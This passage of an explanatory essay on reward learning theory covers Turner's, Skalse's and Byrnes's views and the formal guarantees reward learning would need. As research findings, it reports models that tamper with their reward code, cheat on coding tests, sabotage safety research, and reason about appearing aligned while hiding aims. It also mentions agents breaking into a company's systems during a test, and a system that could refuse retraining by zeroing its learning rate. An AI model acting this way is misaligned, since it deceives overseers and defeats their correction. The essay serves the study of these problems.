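
Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not trying to activate his brain's reward system, though past rewards helped form his loyalty to his friends. Turner also cites a medical case, published in 1986, of a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode and found it so pleasurable that she neglected her family and hygiene. Under the distinction between inner and outer alignment, ordinary human values are failures of inner alignment, and they are the only human-compatible values anyone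 has observed.

This is a good reason to doubt that the strategy is the only one, but it does not provide an alternative. Turner identifies the central problem as predicting which dispositions a training signal will instil, and nobody can yet do that reliably. The human example is only partly reassuring, because kind people and murderers have much the same reward system.

Errors in the reward still matter on Turner's view. If the diamond-maker's trainer cannot tell diamonds from cut glass, training strengthens whatever habits produce either. But he thinks such errors matter most in the early and middle stages of training, when the system's values are still forming, and he would concentrate on those stages because a very capable system could refuse further training by setting its own learning rate to zero.

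### How much Skalse's answer covers

Skalse answers in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that his theory concerns what follows from pursuing a goal, however the system came to have it. He lists *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), co-written by Turner, among the outside work that contributes to his aims. It is about the tendency of many kinds of decision-maker, not only ideal maximisers, to seek power. Such results do not depend on how the system was trained.

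The answer is fully adequate for systems that optimise reward directly. A developer who generates thousands of responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest is optimising for reward, whatever goals the language model has. So is a program that searches through plans and scores each one with a reward function. Errors in the reward function then have exactly the effects that Skalse studies.

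The theory also says something about Turner's chisel. If two reward functions have the same policy order, the expected return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive number a, plus a constant. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the network. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J_2(\pi_\theta) = a\,\nabla_\theta J_1(\pi_\theta)$$

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which a small change to θ raises the return fastest, and policy-gradient methods try to follow it. Two equivalent reward functions therefore update the network in the same direction on average, even if neither becomes its goal. In practice, training estimates this direction from samples, and one function may give much noisier estimates than the other, which is one reason potential shaping can speed up learning.

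A reward function that misstates the goal can still be useful for training. Rewarding a dog for every lifted paw is a poor substitute for the trainer's real goal, since the dog could collect treats forever by raising and lowering its paw. But it may be an excellent first stage of training. The STARC distance does not measure how useful a reward function is for training.

A distance of zero doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose the kitchen robot trains on exactly the right reward function, but in kitchens where every clean surface shines, and it learns to make surfaces shine. In a house with matt worktops, it keeps polishing them and never moves on. The regret bound covers changes of policy that do not lower the return under the learned reward. Here the learned reward is the true one, so the bound guarantees only that such changes do not lower the true return, which is trivial. The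 robot's polishing earns a poor return under the true reward, so the bound does not cover it.

This is a failure of inner alignment, which Skalse leaves out and thinks may be the larger problem. His answer therefore defends the theory as an account of goals and of the damage that wrong goals do. It does not show that a developer with a proven reward function can give a neural network the corresponding goal, or address Turner's claim that developers may not need such a function.

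### Byrnes on the design of reward functions

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems built on the brain's learning methods might behave, thinks outer and inner misalignment are both real problems. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects future systems to learn continually and to evaluate plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward. In such a system, inner misalignment occurs when the value function assigns too high a value to a plan the agent has not yet tried.

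This kind of error often corrects itself, because the agent carries out the plan, receives a poor reward and revises its estimate. Byrnes identifies two exceptions. The agent might do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere. It might also avoid the experience that would change its mind, just as people refuse an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts.

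Byrnes is less worried about recent language models because he attributes most of their competence to imitating human text. Using numbers he admits are invented, he supposes that an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. The chance rises to 0.1 percent after the model learns from text, 1 percent after RLHF and 30 percent after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On those figures, imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in orders of magnitude. He thinks human-like decency tends to come with human-like skill, but he expects this protection to weaken as developers select harder for success by any means.

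*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that researchers neglect the reward function, the part of the program that matters most. If a developer swaps the rewards for winning and losing in a program like AlphaZero, which teaches itself board games, the program becomes very good at losing. Yet by the paper's estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

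He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The reward function can penalise only the lies that someone detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an undetected lie gains the agent 1, a detected lie costs it 10, and honesty is worth 0. If p is the chance of detection, the expected reward for a lie is

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$$

which is positive whenever p is below about 9 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 1 percent, but it also makes concealment more valuable. An agent that can tell which lies are safe learns to tell those.

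Byrnes's tentative remedy, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), is to reward thoughts as well as behaviour. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he vaporises a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise suffering when other people are present and stops updating that recognition when they are absent, so people don't learn that harming someone absent has no unpleasant consequences. He has no working reward function of this kind for an AI system, and he calls the explanation oversimplified.

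Byrnes and Turner agree that people's values are not a copy of a reward function, and Byrnes adds that the outer–inner distinction is much less useful once rewards depend on thoughts. They disagree about the effect of continued training. Turner expects a system to protect its early values, as the tidying robot does. Byrnes expects continual learning to bring a system's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its mistakes, unless the designer finds a way to pause the learning selectively. They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind, since Turner's argument was about simpler algorithms that do not plan with a learned value function.

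Byrnes disagrees with Skalse about where the reward function should come from. He thinks a classifier trained on human judgements works in RLHF only because developers optimise against it lightly, and that a powerful agent would find inputs that fool it. He wants the reward function to be short, readable code instead. Rewards for thoughts also fit awkwardly into Skalse's mathematics, where reward depends on a state, an action and the next state. The state would have to include the agent's internal workings, which change as it learns. But like Skalse, Byrnes writes that if no suitable reward function exists, it would be good to know.

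### Evidence on what trained systems pursue

Cheating on a task does not show that a system's goal is to get reward. A model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, may be trying to pass the tests, trying to get the reward for passing, or repeating a habit that worked before. Its written reasoning may not show which, because "this will get a higher reward" can be a loose way of saying "this will do well".

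Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested this more directly. Researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game a task, beginning with flattery, and then gave it the chance to rewrite the code that computed its own reward. It did so in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner reasonably counts this as evidence for his view, since the model had many chances to tamper. But tampering is only one way to pursue reward, and a model seeking reward might not have thought of it or might have expected it to fail.

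*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports the most informative experiment on how cheating generalises. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. One trick was to make a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

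The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do harmful things that no reward had encouraged. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

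One of the remedies, *inoculation prompting*, bears directly on Turner's argument. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the same tasks and the same rewards for cheating, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This is strong evidence that what a system comes to value depends on the context in which it receives reward as well as on the reward function.

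The same experiment is evidence that the accuracy of the reward matters. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, so a reward that could not be gamed would have avoided the problem. Errors in a reward function may therefore do more damage than regret on the training tasks would suggest, because they can teach the model a general lesson about how to behave, an effect that Skalse's theorems do not cover. The experiment doesn't establish that the model valued reward for its own sake, and the rates come from a set-up that made cheating easy to discover.

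A case from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This is closer to an interest in reward than ordinary cheating is, and it is some evidence against the view that trained systems care only about their tasks. But the test score is not the reward that shaped the agents in training, and an agent that wanted to complete the task might also study the scorer to find out what counted as success. To separate these motives, researchers would need to give the agents Turner's choice between a high score for unfinished work and finished work with no score.

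## The chain of results that a guarantee would need

A guarantee has to connect every step from a person's data to an agent's behaviour, and most existing theorems cover only one. Nobody has proved, for people's goals in general, that a learned reward function is close to the true one. Such a proof would matter a great deal for any system that searches for whatever scores highest, but it would not show what a trained network ends up pursuing.

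### The form of a complete positive theorem

Suppose a learner receives n pieces of data about a person, and an agent then uses the learned reward function to choose a policy π̂. Write J\* for expected return under the true reward function and D for the gap between the best and worst policies by that standard. If n is large enough and the person stays within a stated distance of the assumed behavioural model, a complete theorem would guarantee that

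$$P\Big(\max_\pi J^\star(\pi)-J^\star(\hat\pi)\le L\,D\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The theorem would have to give numerical values for the required n and the loss L, and someone would have to be able to check the assumption about the person.

The learned reward can be wrong because the data were limited, because the model of the person was wrong, or because the agent has moved to a new environment where old ambiguities start to matter. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is at most the sum of these errors. The constant U from the regret bound converts that distance into a loss. If the agent also falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, by a share o of that reward's own range, this adds at most o:

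$$L = U\,(e_{\text{data}}+e_{\text{model}}+e_{\text{move}})+o$$

All the numbers in this table are invented, except that 0.5 is the smallest error anyone can guarantee when a learner infers rewards from demonstrations with a slightly wrong discount factor:

| | Every link holds | Discount factor slightly wrong | U is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error from limited data | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Error from the model of the person | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
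| Error from the new environment | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| U | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Shortfall in optimisation, o | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Limit on the loss, as a share of D | 18% | 210% | 402% |

No policy can lose more than 100 percent of D, so the last two limits are useless. Improving another result in the chain hardly helps, since with the wrong discount factor, halving the error from limited data lowers the limit only from 210 to 208 percent. The probability δ is also easy to misread, because it doesn't include the chance that the theorem's assumption about the person is false. If the limit holds with 99 percent probability when the assumption is true, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is false, the developer can count on the limit with a probability of only about 79 percent.

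The chain can also break when the data are comparisons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which judges value a situation for what it leads to, and the learner mistakes this for the reward of the situation itself. An agent tries a door that opens, say, 10 percent of the time. Behind it is a room where the reward is −1 per step, and from there the agent can collect a prize of 100 and start again. The best policy averages a reward of 8.25 per step. But judges rate the room highly because the prize comes next, so an agent trained on the learned reward stays in the room forever and gets −1 per step.

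The existing results cover the chain unevenly:

| Link | What a proof must show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Language for goals | a reward function expresses the person's goal, or nearly does | settled for exact expression of several kinds of goal; missing for approximations |
| Amount of data | a stated number of observations is enough | proved only for small idealised settings |
| Ambiguity | the data leave no harmful doubt where the agent will act | proved for Boltzmann-rational behaviour in the original environment; a new one needs extra assumptions |
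| Model of the person | a small error in the model causes a small error in the reward | proved only for idealised settings; false in general for demonstrations with a wrong discount factor or transition function |
| From distance to loss | a small distance limits the loss | proved for known, finite environments; a usefully small U is often missing |
| Optimisation | the agent's method loses little despite the remaining error | proved if someone already knows a limit on the error |
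| Checking | someone can confirm the assumptions about the person | missing |

The links must also use the same measure of closeness. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. A learned value function might match the first three exactly but give the crash a value of 1. It is right about three quarters of the settings, yet an agent that fully optimises it causes the crash. The paper proves that if people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, such a catastrophic function can pass any accuracy test that tolerates even one wrong state. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so even a guaranteed error rate of one in a million would not rule this out. A theorem about average accuracy therefore cannot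 replace one about distance or regret.

### The nearest thing to an end-to-end theorem

One recent result joins several of these links. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a system that chooses among an existing model's answers instead of retraining the model. Every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and for any prompt the model produces an acceptable one with probability at least γ. The learner sees n prompts, each with k correctly labeled answers. For each new prompt, it must then choose from k new answers, and it may fail to pick an acceptable one on at most a fraction ε of new prompts.

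Whether this is possible depends on which reward functions the learner considers, and the true one must be among them. The *alignment dimension*, d, is the length of the longest list of answer pairs that meets two conditions. Both answers in a pair must respond to the same prompt, and for every way of choosing a winner from each pair, some reward function under consideration must accept all the winners and reject all the losers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if and only if d is finite.

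The method first learns to spot the acceptable answer in a pair that contains exactly one. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose there are B unacceptable candidates and the method is right about every pair that contains one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. Each acceptable answer then wins at least B times. An unacceptable answer can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable ones, so it cannot come first.

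The method needs candidates and training prompts in roughly these numbers:

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{\epsilon}, \qquad n \approx \frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\Big(d+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

If γ is 0.2, ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and d is 10, this means 19 candidates per prompt and about 105,000 training prompts, ignoring an unspecified constant and some logarithmic factors. These values are also invented, because nobody knows d for a realistic set of human goals.

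Unusually, the theorem covers the data, the learning and the choice of answer together. But it assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, and that all acceptable answers are equally good. As Hanneke and colleagues note, these assumptions fit tasks where a program can check the answer, and those are the tasks that need reward learning least. The guarantee also allows the system to fail on one prompt in 20. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the same concern about guarantees that limit only average regret, because in some settings a single error could cause large-scale harm.

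The result is surprising mainly because a system can choose well without first learning which answers are acceptable. Suppose the candidates are doses of a medicine, and each patient has a safe limit that can't be predicted from data about other patients. If the candidates are a patient's highest safe dose and the next one up, and there are many possible doses, a learner that marks every dose safe or unsafe in advance does hardly better than a coin toss. A system that waits to see the candidates can choose the smallest, which is safe if any of them is. A numerical score that falls as the dose rises would also work here, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical scores are enough in general.

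### The form of a complete negative theorem

A complete negative theorem would establish that every method fails for somebody. Here a "method" includes the choice of what to observe or ask as well as the choice of algorithm:

$$\inf_{\text{methods}}\;\sup_{\text{plausible people}} P(\text{loss} > L\,D) > \delta$$

A proof that reward learning fails would have to cover demonstrations in several environments, comparisons, direct questions, help from other AI systems, and every combination of these. It would also have to assume plausible people, because a proof that relies on someone who wants the opposite of everything they pursue does not show that a method fails for anyone real.

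The known impossibility results are narrower. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the learner has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on. The transfer theorems cover demonstrations in one environment, so they don't apply when a patient directly compares a cure with death.

The standard of closeness also matters. As with the earlier pair (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), an agent that reliably finds the best action loses nothing by confusing (3, 0, 0) with (1, 0.99, 0). But their STARC distance is 0.496, close to the 0.5 in Skalse and Abate's theorem on wrong discount factors.

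Hanneke and colleagues give a sharper example. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, one that is always acceptable and one whose acceptability varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. No finite amount of data is enough to learn this reward function on new prompts. But a system that chooses the always-acceptable answer whenever it is among the candidates needs no training data, and it fails only when none of the candidates is acceptable. So even if we proved that a reward function can't be learned, it could still be possible to build a system that behaves well.

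Hanneke and colleagues did prove both halves in their own setting, including that no algorithm succeeds if the alignment dimension is infinite. They could do this because they fixed the kind of data, the possible reward functions and the standard of success. Proving a similar result for reward learning as a whole would require a description of everything people can reveal about what they want.

### How much data the inference needs

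Most of the theory of ambiguity assumes unlimited data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption for a learner that tries to find all the reward functions compatible with an expert's behaviour. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, they proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples from a simulator of the order of

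$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)$$

Sampling every state and action equally often matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors. With two states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 million samples. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it gives about 10¹⁵. Theorists usually consider polynomial growth like this efficient, but a learner that treats every state separately could never collect that much data.

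Even complete success would give the learner only the set of compatible rewards, which leaves the true reward ambiguous. Without a simulator, the aim has to be more modest. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work on learning from fixed recordings that aims instead for two sets, one inside the set of compatible rewards and one that contains it.

Assumptions about the form of the reward reduce the amount of data a learner needs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many demonstrations. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better when the model is correct and the environment is deterministic. However, the error measure barely counts mistakes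 about features that have little effect on behaviour, so the learner can stay badly wrong about those features. If the model of the person is wrong, the weights converge to the values that best fit the person's behaviour, which may not reflect what the person wants.

Many reward functions can fit the same expert's behavior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of them as the standard, then bounds how quickly an estimate approaches it. This makes convergence well defined, but the rule is the researchers' choice and isn't derived from the expert's behavior, so it gives no assurance that the chosen reward will be right in a new environment.

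Another approach needs no model of how people make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone can state a limit on how far each of several demonstrators falls short of optimal. A driving school might certify that each of three drivers falls short by at most 5 percent. The learner then rejects every reward function under which any of the drivers does worse than that. If the stated limits are small and some mixture of the drivers' behaviour is close to optimal, the best driving is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. In constructed cases where the bound on this remaining shortfall shrinks towards zero, two standard methods keep a constant error.

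Such a certificate seems easier to check than Boltzmann rationality, since examiners already grade drivers. But the examiner must know what good driving is, which is part of what the learner is trying to learn. A reward function that gives every step the same reward also passes every test, because nobody does badly under it, but it gives an agent no guidance. Kim and colleagues add further conditions to deal with this.

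### Hidden states and other agents

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe a single agent that sees the whole state of its environment, but people usually see only part of theirs. If someone looking for coffee opens an empty cupboard, a learner that wrongly assumes they knew it was empty may conclude that they enjoy opening empty cupboards. A model of such a person has to include their beliefs. The best policy may also depend on what happened earlier, since the current view does not reveal the whole state. Skalse and Abate point out that the results on equivalence and distance would need generalising as well, and most of their other results rest on those.

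Other agents cause a deeper problem. A theorist might try to cover every case by letting rewards and transitions depend on the whole history. Skalse observes that even then some deterministic policy is always optimal, whereas in a game an agent may need to be unpredictable. Suppose a robot hides a key in one of two drawers, and a burglar who knows its habits searches the likelier one. If the robot uses the left drawer with probability p, the key is safe with probability

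$$J(p)=\min(p,\,1-p)$$

Always using the left drawer scores 0, and so does always using the right, but tossing a coin scores 0.5. In a Markov decision process, a coin toss between two policies that score 0 must also score 0. The burglar responds to the robot's probabilities and not only to the drawer it used, so no fixed transition function can describe the situation.

Expected return is then no longer a linear function of how often the agent takes each step. The characterisation of the policy order, the regret bounds for the STARC distance and the rule for stopping early all depend on that linearity, so none of them carries over automatically. Skalse suggests letting the transition function depend on the agent's action probabilities. He studied such environments with Bell, Linsefors and Oesterheld in 2021, and they called them *Newcomblike*, after a philosophical puzzle in which someone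 has predicted a player's choice. An assistant that negotiates for its owner would need a guarantee that covers these environments, because the other side will try to anticipate its offers.

### Preferences that change and sources that conflict

The guarantee uses a single J\* to compare policies, which assumes that the person's reward function stays the same. Suppose the person prefers A to B 73 percent of the time in one year and 27 percent in the next. A learner that pools equal amounts of data from both years would estimate a 50 percent preference and rate A and B as equally good, which was true in neither year.

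Using only recent data helps up to a point. In an invented case, a judge makes 100 comparisons a week between two nearly equal options, and the difference in their rewards drifts by 0.02 a week. An estimate from the last w weeks has a typical sampling error of about 0.2/√w and an error from drift of about 0.01w. The total is lowest, at about 0.14, when w is around five, and decades of older data would not reduce it. A theorem would need a limit on how fast preferences change. It would also have to specify whether the person's earlier or later wishes count. If only the later ones do, an assistant might score well by making the person easier to please.

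Different sources can also disagree about what a person prefers at a given moment. In Skalse's example, people typically say that they prefer dark chocolate but choose light chocolate when offered both. Suppose a learner combines this evidence in the usual way, with Bayes' theorem. It starts undecided and assumes that each statement and each choice independently reveals the true preference 80 percent of the time. After 10 statements in favour of dark chocolate and 12 choices of light, the odds are 16 to 1 for light. With the counts reversed, they are 16 to 1 for dark. The learner is confident in both cases, but its conclusion depends only on which source it has more data from.

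The data show that one source must have erred at least ten times in a row, but not which one. Skalse's simplest remedy is to take one candidate reward function from each source and apply the worst-case rule to them. A mixed box of chocolates does tolerably well under both candidates, but the guarantee holds only if at least one source is right. He also suggests borrowing voting rules from social choice theory, keeping options open in case better evidence arrives, and letting the system ask questions. Voting has a weakness here, because a second questionnaire with the same flaw would add a second vote. A guarantee still needs a theorem that limits the loss when every source is somewhat wrong, which is the usual case.

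### Whether worst-case bounds matter in practice

The history of deep learning is a reason to doubt this approach. Classical learning theory bounds a model's error on new examples based on how many patterns that kind of model could fit. A large neural network can fit even random labels, so the classical bounds allow it to be wrong about nearly every new example. Yet large networks trained on real data often do well on new examples. Worst-case theorems about reward learning might be too pessimistic in the same way.

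Skalse accepts that upper bounds on the data a method needs are usually far above what it needs in practice, but he still expects them to help compare methods. If one method's bound grows polynomially and another's exponentially, the first will probably need less data in practice too. He adds that lower bounds must hold in practice as well as in theory, but this is true only for the hardest cases a bound covers. The figure of 10¹⁵ samples means that some task of that size needs that many, and an ordinary household task may need far fewer.

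The example with one always-acceptable answer suggests a better reply. That problem is infinitely hard as measured by the VC dimension, the classical measure of difficulty, but its alignment dimension is 0. A useless bound can be a sign that theorists have measured the wrong thing, and in this case more theory corrected the mistake.

When theory fails, testing is also a weaker substitute in reward learning than in image classification. A developer can test an image classifier on new images, but an agent that optimises a reward model will leave the situations in which the model was tested. This makes theory more valuable for reward learning, though the greater need doesn't tighten loose bounds. UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the largest current hardware, and complains that most explanations of why language models fail in unfamiliar situations are made after the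 fact and could not have predicted the failure.

### The forecast and the work since

In February 2025, Skalse forecast a theory of reward learning within one to three years. In the same series of posts, he wrote that he would probably not work on it himself for at least the next two years. He was still interested in it but wanted to study questions about guaranteed safe AI, and he published a list of open problems for others to take up. The forecast therefore depended largely on other people. The three years end in early 2028, and after 20 months the theory is still a set of separate results.

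Several groups have worked on those pieces since. The fast rates for demonstrations come from EPFL in Switzerland, the tournament theorem from Purdue University, the work on imperfect demonstrators from MIT and three other institutions, and the railway example from Dovetail Research and the University of São Paulo. Most of this work concerns how much data is needed, imperfect demonstrators and the dangers of optimisation. There has been much less progress on changing preferences and conflicting sources, where even the right definitions are unclear.

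Public funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project may help, since the project supports outside researchers and includes reward learning among its priorities. UK AISI asks for theoretical models of the obstacles to good reward models, including judges who see only part of an output or lack the time to check it. It also asks whether developers who keep repairing exploitable training tasks are left with the exploits that are hardest to catch. In learning theory, it invites impossibility results as well as new algorithms. Much of its learning-theory agenda is about what training does to a network, a question Skalse's programme leaves out.

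AI systems that produce mathematical proofs could speed up some of this work, since several of Skalse's problems are already stated precisely enough for them. One is whether an efficient algorithm can decide if two reward functions have the same optimal policies under every transition function. Another is exactly which errors learning from comparisons can tolerate in its model of the judge. The burglar and chocolate problems are harder to give to these systems, because someone first has to decide what a good guarantee would be. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions about people, but testing those assumptions still takes experiments.
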